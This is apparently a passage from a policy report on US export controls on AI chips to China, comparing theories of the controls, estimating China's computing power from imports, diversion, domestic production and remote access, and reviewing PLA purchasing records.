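Neomercantilists believe that governments should manage trade and industry to increase national wealth and power. Kingma's master's thesis on the chip dispute, *Wired for Competition* (2024), identifies three assumptions behind this view: economic strength and national security are inseparable, one country's gain is another's loss, and the state should intervene in strategic industries. Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List made such arguments for protecting young American and German industries from British competition. Kingma also cites the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who found that dominant economies favour free trade until rising competitors threaten their most valuable industries.

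If American officials think this way, they should subsidise domestic chipmaking, sell finished chips at a profit and withhold the tools for making them. Congress passed chip subsidies in August 2022, and the export controls followed two months later, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. But the controls also deprived American companies of a large export market, which a neomercantilist government would normally try to protect.

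Neomercantilism explains the January 2026 policy much better. The administration allowed sales of a finished product, took a quarter of the proceeds, put American customers first and kept the best manufacturing equipment out of China. In *China's Strategic Response to U.S. Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*, Abdullah, Muhamad and Roslam (2026) attribute the similar relaxations of 2025 more to "economic pragmatism" than to reconciliation. But they also see the second Trump term as a time of more systematic containment, so their version of neomercantilism is compatible with both tighter and looser controls.

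Techno-nationalists focus more narrowly on a country's own technological ability. Hanif and Murtaza, in *Semiconductors, Strategic Vulnerability and Selective Decoupling*, use techno-nationalism to explain why China wants to control every part of the chip supply chain. It can also explain why China discouraged purchases of the H20, a decision that puzzles realists. A techno-nationalist government might accept weaker computers for a few years so that its own chipmakers have customers.

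Both governments promote AI in some places and restrict it in others. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) finds that American policy, in documents up to July 2026, promoted the spread of AI within a preferred group while restricting supplies to strategic competitors. China promotes its models abroad but keeps tight rules on AI services at home.

### Firms, Congress and agencies

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, accept that threats and power matter but argue that laws and institutions determine which tools a government uses. They expected the United States to keep favoring executive-run export controls over large-scale industrial policy, and China to keep relying on state-led investment. They also thought domestic commercial and political pressure would restrain both sides more than power-based accounts suggest.

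The executive branch made all three American decisions, as they would have expected, and what happened in January 2026 looks like the commercial restraint they described. But institutions cannot explain why the same president then tightened policy, so an explanation also has to consider what the different actors wanted.

Phenomenal World (2025) reports that when the administration invited comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware. By October that consensus among the companies was breaking down, and in December Trump announced the H200 sales. This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, though companies may also have spoken up because they saw that the president was open to the sales.

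The November rule is a less clear case. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* shows that officials were working on it by late August, well before the Nvidia scandal. Agencies were also in open conflict, with Treasury Secretary Bessent complaining that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the Commerce Department, which is responsible for export controls, was more cautious than the Treasury about upsetting Beijing.

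Yet days after the rule appeared, Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits, as Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports. This would fit a policy of selling older chips and denying the newest ones, but the November rule doesn't separate the two, because it also counts rented H200s towards its threshold.

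China's domestic politics are harder to observe, but the interests of companies that use AI chips obviously conflict with those of companies that make them. American suppliers had approval to sell 150,000 H200-class chips to Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 to Alibaba, so some large users apparently wanted them. The Chinese government sided with domestic chipmakers by discouraging such purchases.

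### Chip restrictions as a game

Woods treats the dispute as a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees that move and chooses its best reply. The leader can work out this reply in advance and chooses its own move accordingly.

*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives the textbook version with two companies selling the same product. Each unit costs c to make, and the price is p₀ minus α times the companies' total output. If both choose their output at the same time, each earns (p₀ − c)²/9α. If one chooses first, it produces more, and the other's best response is to produce less. The first company then earns (p₀ − c)²/8α and the second earns (p₀ − c)²/16α.

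In Woods's version, the United States moves first by choosing how strict to make its controls, on a continuous scale, and China responds. He concludes that the United States can use its advantage in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. The example below is much simpler, with two choices for each country, and its numbers are invented rather than taken from Woods.

Suppose chip sales are worth 1 point a year to the United States, and its technological lead is worth 2 points for each year that China has no advanced chips. Advanced chips are worth 3 points a year to China, minus 1 point if it has to buy them. Building its own industry costs China 12 points and takes five years. After that, the United States has neither the sales nor the lead.

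| US move | Chinese reply | Five years: US / China | Fifteen years: US / China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | Buy | 5 / 10 | 15 / 30 |
| Sell | Build | 5 / −2 | 5 / 28 |
| Restrict | Go without | 10 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Restrict | Build | 10 / −12 | 10 / 18 |

Over five years, China has no reason to build factories because they would be ready too late. The United States gets 10 points by restricting sales and 5 by selling, so it restricts. Over fifteen years, China would rather buy than build if it can (30 points against 28), but it will build if the United States cuts it off (18 against 0). Because China would build, the United States would get 10 points by restricting, not the 30 it would get if China went without. It gets 15 by selling, so it sells.

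The length of the contest matters a great deal, and International Center for Law & Economics (2025) argues that this is true of AI. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, China will not have time to replace the chips it has lost. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient first and the controls may backfire.

Controls on chipmaking machines can make restricting chips better than selling them, even over the longer contest. If the controls stretch the building time from five years to ten, the United States gets 20 points from restricting chips. This is a good argument for keeping the machine controls whatever happens to chip sales.

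Selling works only if China believes sales will continue. In the fifteen-year example, suppose the United States might cut China off after five years, and China would start building only then. A risk of about 12% is enough to make building from the start the better choice for China. After the reversals over the H20, a Chinese planner could easily estimate a higher risk. If China is going to build anyway, the United States does better by restricting (10 points) than by selling (5).

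China can also move first. When it restricted magnet exports in April 2025, the United States made concessions rather than wait years for new suppliers.

A game like this assumes that each government knows its interests and acts on them as one person would, which is hard to reconcile with the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick. In *When the chips are down* (2023), Woods instead simulated governments that learn by trial and error. The results of such models still depend on their builders' assumptions. *Mathematical Formulation of the Simulation*, for instance, includes an equation in which Chinese investment increases when American controls tighten, so its results can't be used to test whether the controls had that effect.

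### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls often argue that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. The timing supports this argument. According to Brown Political Review, the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan. Made in China 2025 followed a year later. On this view, more sales to China would have earned American companies some money and kept China dependent on them for a few more years, but would not have changed its plans.

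The reply is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they had lacked. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the earlier programme greatly expanded Chinese production but fell far short of its target, and that customers showed little interest in the more advanced Chinese chips and machines. The controls then spurred central and regional governments and companies to act. An AI company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to use an inferior Chinese chip, but once it loses that option, it becomes the test customer that a Chinese chipmaker needs.

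Spending figures give this reply some support. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says Chinese chip investment dipped slightly in early 2025 while spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53%. This is roughly what one would expect if the controls had pushed China to invest in the part of the supply chain where it was most exposed. However, some of the increase could come from stockpiling foreign machines, which would not by itself make China more self-reliant.

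The controls probably sped up an existing policy, but China's government has not relied on them to create demand for Chinese chips. Officials would have had little reason to discourage purchases of the H20 if they thought Chinese companies had already lost interest in American chips.

### Three decisions compared

The table compares each explanation with the three American decisions. Except for the forecasts by Wu and colleagues and by Bradford and colleagues, the entries are reconstructions of what each school should have expected. Such predictions are easier to get right because the outcome is already known.

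| Explanation | October 2022: broad controls | January 2026: easier H200 sales | November 2026: limits on overseas computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural realism and power transition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Balance of threat | Yes, because of the PLA | Only if the threat had eased | No, relations were improving |
| Weaponized interdependence | Yes, but not the date | Only if magnets count as a chokepoint | Yes, including the collection of user information |
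| Neomercantilism | Partly: subsidies, but lost exports | Yes | Partly: helps US data-centre companies, hurts Nvidia |
| Domestic politics | The tool, but not its severity | Yes, if lobbying worked | The tool, but not the direction |
| Stackelberg model | Yes, if officials expected a short contest | Yes, if they expected a long one and trusted China to keep buying | Yes, if they expected a short contest |
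| Neoclassical realism (Wu and colleagues) | Explained afterwards | No | Tightening yes, alliance no |

Structural realism explains two of the three cases with very few assumptions. January 2026 is the most informative case because the schools differ on it. Neomercantilism, mutual dependence and lobbying can each explain it, and all three may have contributed.

Licensing records could help to separate them. A House committee found that by 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. Broadband Breakfast reports that the buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon had linked to the Chinese military. A government guided mainly by military threat would have been expected to turn those companies down first. (The approvals are not completed sales, and Nvidia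 said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.)

The date of each approval would be even more useful. If approvals rose whenever China released more magnets, that would point to bargaining. If they rose when American customers had enough chips, that would favor the neomercantilist explanation, and if they followed Huang's meetings with Trump, lobbying would look more important. Drafts of the November rule from before the Nvidia scandal would show whether officials were worried about Chinese military power, Congress or another department.

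Future decisions will also test these explanations. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days after BIS released the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If China restricts magnets again and the United States then relaxes the rule, mutual dependence will explain that decision better than the balance of power. If the United States finds other magnet suppliers and still sells H200s, the sales will look more like the result of neomercantilism or lobbying.

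For China, one could compare chips with industries where no foreign government has threatened its supplies. If Beijing pushes companies just as hard to buy Chinese products in those industries, its chip policy probably owes more to techno-nationalism than to fear of being cut off.

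## How much computing power China has under the controls

The US government has not published an estimate of how much computing power China has, although most explanations of the chip controls assume that they limit it. Outside researchers estimate it from company accounts, indictments, customs records and press reports. They estimate that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about three million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a seventh of the world total. The true figure could easily be a million higher or lower.

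These counts are in H100 equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. This is a fair guide to training, but it undervalues chips suited to inference, such as the H20. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. They count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents, but their combined memory speed matches that of about 1.8 million H100s.

### Four sources of supply

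ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides the supply into legal imports, diverted chips, Chinese-made chips, and chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over a network. The table takes three of its four estimates. For diverted chips it uses Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on more cases. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.)

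| Source | Estimate to about the end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | BIS approved some 880,000 H200-class chips, but shipments stalled |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Probably grew, but estimates differ widely |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Huawei alone may add 880,000 |
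| Remote access abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | New licence requirement from November |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. These imports are mostly A100s bought before October 2022, A800s and H800s from the following year, and H20s. The figure for 2026 is less certain. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so delivering every chip that BIS approved would have added nearly twice as much computing power as all earlier legal imports together. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported in the spring that shipments had stalled, and by November Nvidia had stopped them. Deliveries were therefore probably far smaller than approvals.

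Remote access is the least certain entry. ChinaTalk's analyst assigned a range to each known project, ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges many thousands of times, and added a multiplier for unreported data centres. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance with the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

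ChinaTalk's own total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Those limits are almost exactly the sums of its four low estimates and its four high ones. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the range is probably too wide. Some errors should cancel out, since a mistake about where a chip ended up would raise one estimate and lower another.

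There are two rough checks on the total. A companion estimate in ChinaTalk, based on how many chips Chinese AI companies would need for the work they do, also reached 2.8 million. Its author says it involves a good deal of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. The second check is a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the two million that the table places inside China. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only half as many.

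### Counting each chip once

Counts of chips diverted to China can easily include the same chip twice. A server diverted from a legitimate supply chain and resold in China can appear both in an American indictment and in a newspaper's investigation of the Chinese market. Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of the total, about 530,000 from diversion cases and 700,000 from the resale market. It then blends the two, since adding them would nearly double the result.

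Nvidia chips that a company in Malaysia rents to a Chinese customer count as remote access. If the company ships them to China, they count as diverted chips instead. Many Huawei processors contain silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, but each processor counts once, as a Chinese-made chip, with no separate entry for its foreign parts.

Published estimates of China's share of world computing power differ largely because they include different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that China has about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, including chips made there, and the United States has 72%. ChinaTalk's total for China is about 14% because it adds chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Relying on the 5% figure alone would understate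 the computing power China can use by about two-thirds.

### How many chips have been diverted?

Epoch AI's known cases total about 282,000 H100 equivalents, most of them from two cases. In the larger case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through another company. Prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest they believe most of the $2.5 billion did. The second case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre firm at the centre of the Nvidia scandal.

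Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the trade, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It bases this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either, and this uncertainty affects the diversion estimate more than any other.

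SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives a much higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts by itself and roughly twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling. So 1.5 gigawatts would run about 2.1 million H100s if the firm is counting only the chips' own power, or about 1.1 million if it is counting the rest too. Newer chips would provide more computing for the same power. Epoch AI's upper limit is 1.6 million, but its estimate stops at the end of 2025, so chips that arrived later could explain some of the difference.

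The public part of the firm's evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Because the customs category includes ordinary servers, they also look at prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and they think only AI servers cost that much. They estimate the trade at at least $11 billion or so in 2026.

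The prices are good evidence that many of these servers contain AI chips, but weaker evidence of how many are illegal. The firm acknowledges that trade figures rarely match, and an average price doesn't show the mix of goods. The memory shortage has also raised costs across the industry, although it could hardly explain a price of $400,000. Licensed H200s might widen the gap too, because China could record a chip made in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if it came legally through the United States for testing.

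The public figures also account for far less than the 1.5 gigawatts claimed. At $400,000 a server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. If the chips were Nvidia B200s, they would draw about 0.4 gigawatts before cooling. The rest depends on earlier years and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check the total. The article promotes those data products, which gives the firm a reason to publish striking numbers, but also a reason to protect its reputation for accuracy.

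Epoch AI compared trade records for a single route. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but adding it to the cases above could count some servers twice. Overall, the evidence makes it very likely that several hundred thousand H100 equivalents were diverted, and possible that more than a million were.

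### Nvidia's denials and Megaspeed

Nvidia said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of chip diversion", as Tom's Hardware reported. On 1 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told House investigators that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, and he would not stand by earlier statements that no diversion had happened. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) covers this testimony, but its headline overstates what he said, because he did not admit that Nvidia itself had smuggled anything. He went further before the Senate two days later, when, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he acknowledged for the first time that chips had been smuggled to China.

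The admission confirms that chips are being diverted, which few outsiders still doubted. It adds no information about how many, but it does make Nvidia's earlier statements weaker evidence for a low figure.

The allegations against Megaspeed rest on about 50,000 Nvidia processors that are unaccounted for. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that the company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other firm in South-East Asia. It adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Press investigators counted at least 136,000 processors among the imports, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If all the missing processors went to China, they would amount to about 111,000 H100 equivalents, since most were probably newer chips.

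Some of the chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not inspect. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating.

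### Computing abroad and the year of unclear rules

The remote-access entry probably grew between May 2025 and May 2026, when exporters were unsure whether the US still required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries after abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule.

*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that American firms may have sold advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries that year, though it does not know how many. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is a Washington think tank that wants stronger controls. The title overstates the case, because the Commerce Department's guidance of May 2026 clarified the rule without admitting a failure. FDD notes that orders from South-East Asia surged, but so did ordinary demand for data centres there. Still, the guidance let companies keep using hardware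 they already had, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had bought any.

Chinese companies can do more with these chips than ChinaTalk suggests. ByteDance and Alibaba already train models abroad. ChinaTalk says delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using the chips for large-scale training, but the chips in a training run exchange results with one another inside the data centre, and it matters little if progress reports reach engineers in Beijing a fraction of a second later. A more serious obstacle is that the million H100 equivalents are spread over many sites, so no company can put them all into one training run. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may also get in the way.

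The November 2026 rule may shrink this supply. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Banks have reportedly paused related loans. These reactions are early, since the rule's main deadline is in February 2027, and some orders may resume once companies have licences.

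### What China can make

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in the ledger. Alibaba has sold an estimated 470,000 of its own chips, but they are slow enough to count as only 70,500 H100s. Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon add smaller amounts.

SMIC, the foundry on which Huawei now mostly relies, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Epoch AI reports that its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. A designer can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of pieces without one is:

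yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of each piece. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres would have no defects, compared with 45% of those measuring 400. Huawei moved to smaller pieces in 2026. Its Ascend 910C used two of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly made by TSMC, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400.

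Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the controls of December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and ChangXin, China's main memory maker, is only beginning to produce the stacks in quantity. Huawei has therefore split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and handles the first stage of inference, when the model processes the prompt. The 950DT has the scarce fast memory, which matters most when the model generates its answer.

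Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

- 750,000 950PRs with the slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs, mostly with stockpiled foreign memory
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory

About two-fifths of the resulting computing power depends on foreign memory, so the 2026 figure overstates what Huawei could make if it were cut off completely.

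DeepSeek's plans show how short supply is. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips for a data centre it is building. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of the chip. Сизов's *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, says Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order, and that DeepSeek intends to run models on the chips but has no current plans to train on them. DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

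The order would equal about 80,000 H100s by arithmetic speed but 190,000 by memory speed. It therefore makes sense to use the chips for inference, which often depends more on memory speed, and doing so would free DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training.

### Huawei and Nvidia compared

Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them, so the gap in the total computing power they produce is the product of those two gaps. The table gives Epoch AI's figures.

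| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak 4-bit speed (petaflops) | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Memory speed (GB/s) | 4,000 (950DT) | 8,000 (B300) |
| Total 2026 output (H100 equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average about seven times as powerful, so Huawei's total output of computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate of 1% to 2%, but that compares Huawei with all American production. Nvidia's 2026 output would exceed all the AI computing power sold in earlier years. China's share of the world total has therefore probably fallen during 2026, unless diversion of chips to China was much greater than Epoch AI's estimates for earlier years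 imply.

Huawei does better on some other measures. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as a B300. Huawei also connects more chips into one system. Its next design links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. However, data moving between distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei's less mature software probably also widens the gap with Nvidia again in practice.

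American policy can change China's access to advanced chips faster than Huawei can. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that opening H200 sales cut the performance gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one exportable to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Huawei needs years to achieve a similar improvement. But China gains computing power from the policy change only if Nvidia ships the chips and the Chinese government lets companies buy them.

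The research firm TrendForce, cited by CSIS, forecasts that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, which sounds much better for China. The two findings are compatible, because Chinese companies can gain market share without making more chips if imports fall. Sales are growing too, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. A 50% share means that China depends less on foreign chips, but not that it has enough chips.

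### Why the gap in models is smaller

Chinese models are much closer to American models than Chinese chips are to American chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much computing power as China since 2022. If both supplies grew at that rate and computing power alone determined quality, Chinese models would trail by ln(7.2)/ln(2.5), or a little over two years.

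In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones. The real gap may be a little larger, since American companies do not release all their strongest models to everyone, but it is still well under two years. Several things could explain why the gap is this small. Chinese developers can use chips abroad, learn from American research and train on the outputs of American models. They can also use their best chips for a few training runs and leave other work to weaker ones.

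More efficient methods also let Chinese companies do more with a limited supply of chips, as DeepSeek showed with its H800s. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to compressing models, making inference more efficient and adapting models without retraining all their parameters. But American companies can use these methods too, and often learn them from Chinese papers, so the methods narrow the gap only while Chinese companies use them better.

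Open weights also reduce the need for chips, because when Alibaba or DeepSeek publishes a model, other companies run it on their own hardware and pay for the computing. Outside developers improve the models too. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions often matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. They also found that Chinese developers copied open language-model projects more often in the weeks around major American policy announcements. The rate rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China, against 0.012 for American ones. The timing suggests a link with the controls but does not prove one, because new models and Chinese government support could have attracted developers in the same weeks.

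The chip shortage may do more damage to Chinese companies' business than to their models' test scores. A developer needs one successful training run to publish a good model, but it needs chips every day to serve customers and test new ideas. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and free models explain part of the gap, so it is only weak evidence of a shortage.

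### Does denial slow China or speed up its substitutes?

The case for denying China advanced chips is that it cannot replace them soon enough. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. Epoch AI's projections support the claim about Huawei. Epoch AI expects the performance gap between individual Nvidia and Huawei chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to new designs. It expects Huawei's first chip with roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 to arrive in late 2028, four years after the B200.

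By 2028, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might make about a million H100 equivalents a year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers provided, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11%. On this view, the controls will still be working then, and selling H200s to China in the meantime would give it computing power it could not have produced itself.

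Opponents argue that the controls have helped Chinese industry advance by sending it customers. CSIS reports that Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. A secure laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, partly from older ASML components, though Epoch AI does not expect China to have such machines in production before 2030. Software could also improve as it gains users. Chinese developers who move work to Huawei's Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can fix, much as Nvidia benefited from its early users.

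*Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, forecasts that China will become independent in AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and in advanced high-bandwidth memory in 2028. It cites Huawei's AI chip revenue, which it says rose almost fourteen-fold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That would be nearly two-thirds of the $7.5 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for the whole year, so one of the figures may be wrong or they may cover different products. Revenue can also rise because scarcity makes chips more expensive. If Futurum is right, by 2028 American companies will have lost the Chinese market and the controls will restrict little.

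Supporters and opponents of denial agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Epoch AI's forecast already assumes that ChangXin will raise its production of high-bandwidth memory twenty-fold between the end of 2025 and 2028. Supporters compare China with Nvidia, while opponents compare it with China's own needs. China could supply most of its own market in 2028 and still have a small fraction of American computing power. The gap would matter a great deal to a company training the largest models but little to one running a modest model in a factory.

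The evidence on computing power favours the supporters of denial until at least 2028. The controls help Chinese industry mainly by raising demand for its chips, but Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Its output is limited by a shortage of memory, which more orders cannot soon fix, although the revenue can pay for new factories. Selling H200s to China now would therefore do little to slow Huawei. It would mostly add to China's computing power, unless the Chinese government blocked the purchases.

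Huawei will have used up its foreign memory by 2027, so its output that year will provide an early test. If output falls or stagnates, the controls on memory and equipment are working. If it keeps doubling with Chinese parts, Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 is too low and the opponents' timetable will look much more plausible.

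## What the Chinese military buys and uses

Chinese companies had access to computing power equivalent to about three million H100s at the end of 2025, but nobody has published a credible estimate of how much of it is used for military work. Most of the public evidence of military use comes from PLA units' procurement notices. American technology appears to reach the PLA in three ways: its units buy or rent American chips, they adopt commercial models that Chinese companies trained on American chips, and their researchers train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The chip controls directly restrict only the buying and renting.

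### What a purchasing record proves

A request for proposals is a public invitation to bid. A PLA unit describes the system it wants, often with a budget and a deadline, and companies reply with a design and a price. The unit may then pick a winner, sign a contract, take delivery and use the system, but the request shows only that the unit wanted it. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, explains that Chinese public buyers must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce a winner, so award notices are stronger evidence. Even an award notice does not show that the goods arrived or how they were used.

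Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), built the largest published collection of AI-related PLA requests, with more than 9,000 published in 2023 and 2024. A language model translated the requests and extracted the main details, and the researchers then read a large subset and checked it against the Chinese originals. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes virtual reality, data management and smart manufacturing, so the total is not a count of AI weapons projects. They did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The originals are no longer online and CSET does not cite individual documents, so its findings are hard for outsiders to check.

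The PLA publishes these requests partly to reach companies that have never worked for it. Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and CSET found none for a major weapons system. A secret programme at a state missile maker would not appear among them. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how much the PLA depends on commercial products and understates how much it spends. The bias may also change over time. Once American researchers began reading the requests, buyers had good reason to stop naming Nvidia, so a fall in requests for its chips could mean that buyers want fewer of them or that they are hiding their interest.

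The collection is still a good guide to what PLA units want. Many requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One unit wanted software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict social unrest from news and social media, generate deepfakes, or recognise people by the way they walk. Such requests may reflect weaknesses as well as ambitions, since a unit that could already control 80 aircraft would have less reason to ask for software to do it.

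### Buying American chips

The largest study of hardware purchases, Costello's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (WireScreen, 2026), draws on more than 3,800 purchasing records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of these records name a specific processor. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers include the PLA's Rocket Force, Air Force and Cyberspace Force.

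These totals mix legal and illegal sales. Nvidia had sold the A100 for more than two years before the October 2022 controls, so some of the 177 records may describe purchases that needed no licence at the time. All 70 A800 records date from the year or so when Nvidia could sell that chip in China. The 58 H100 records are better evidence of evasion, because Nvidia began shipping the H100 in quantity only around the time the controls took effect.

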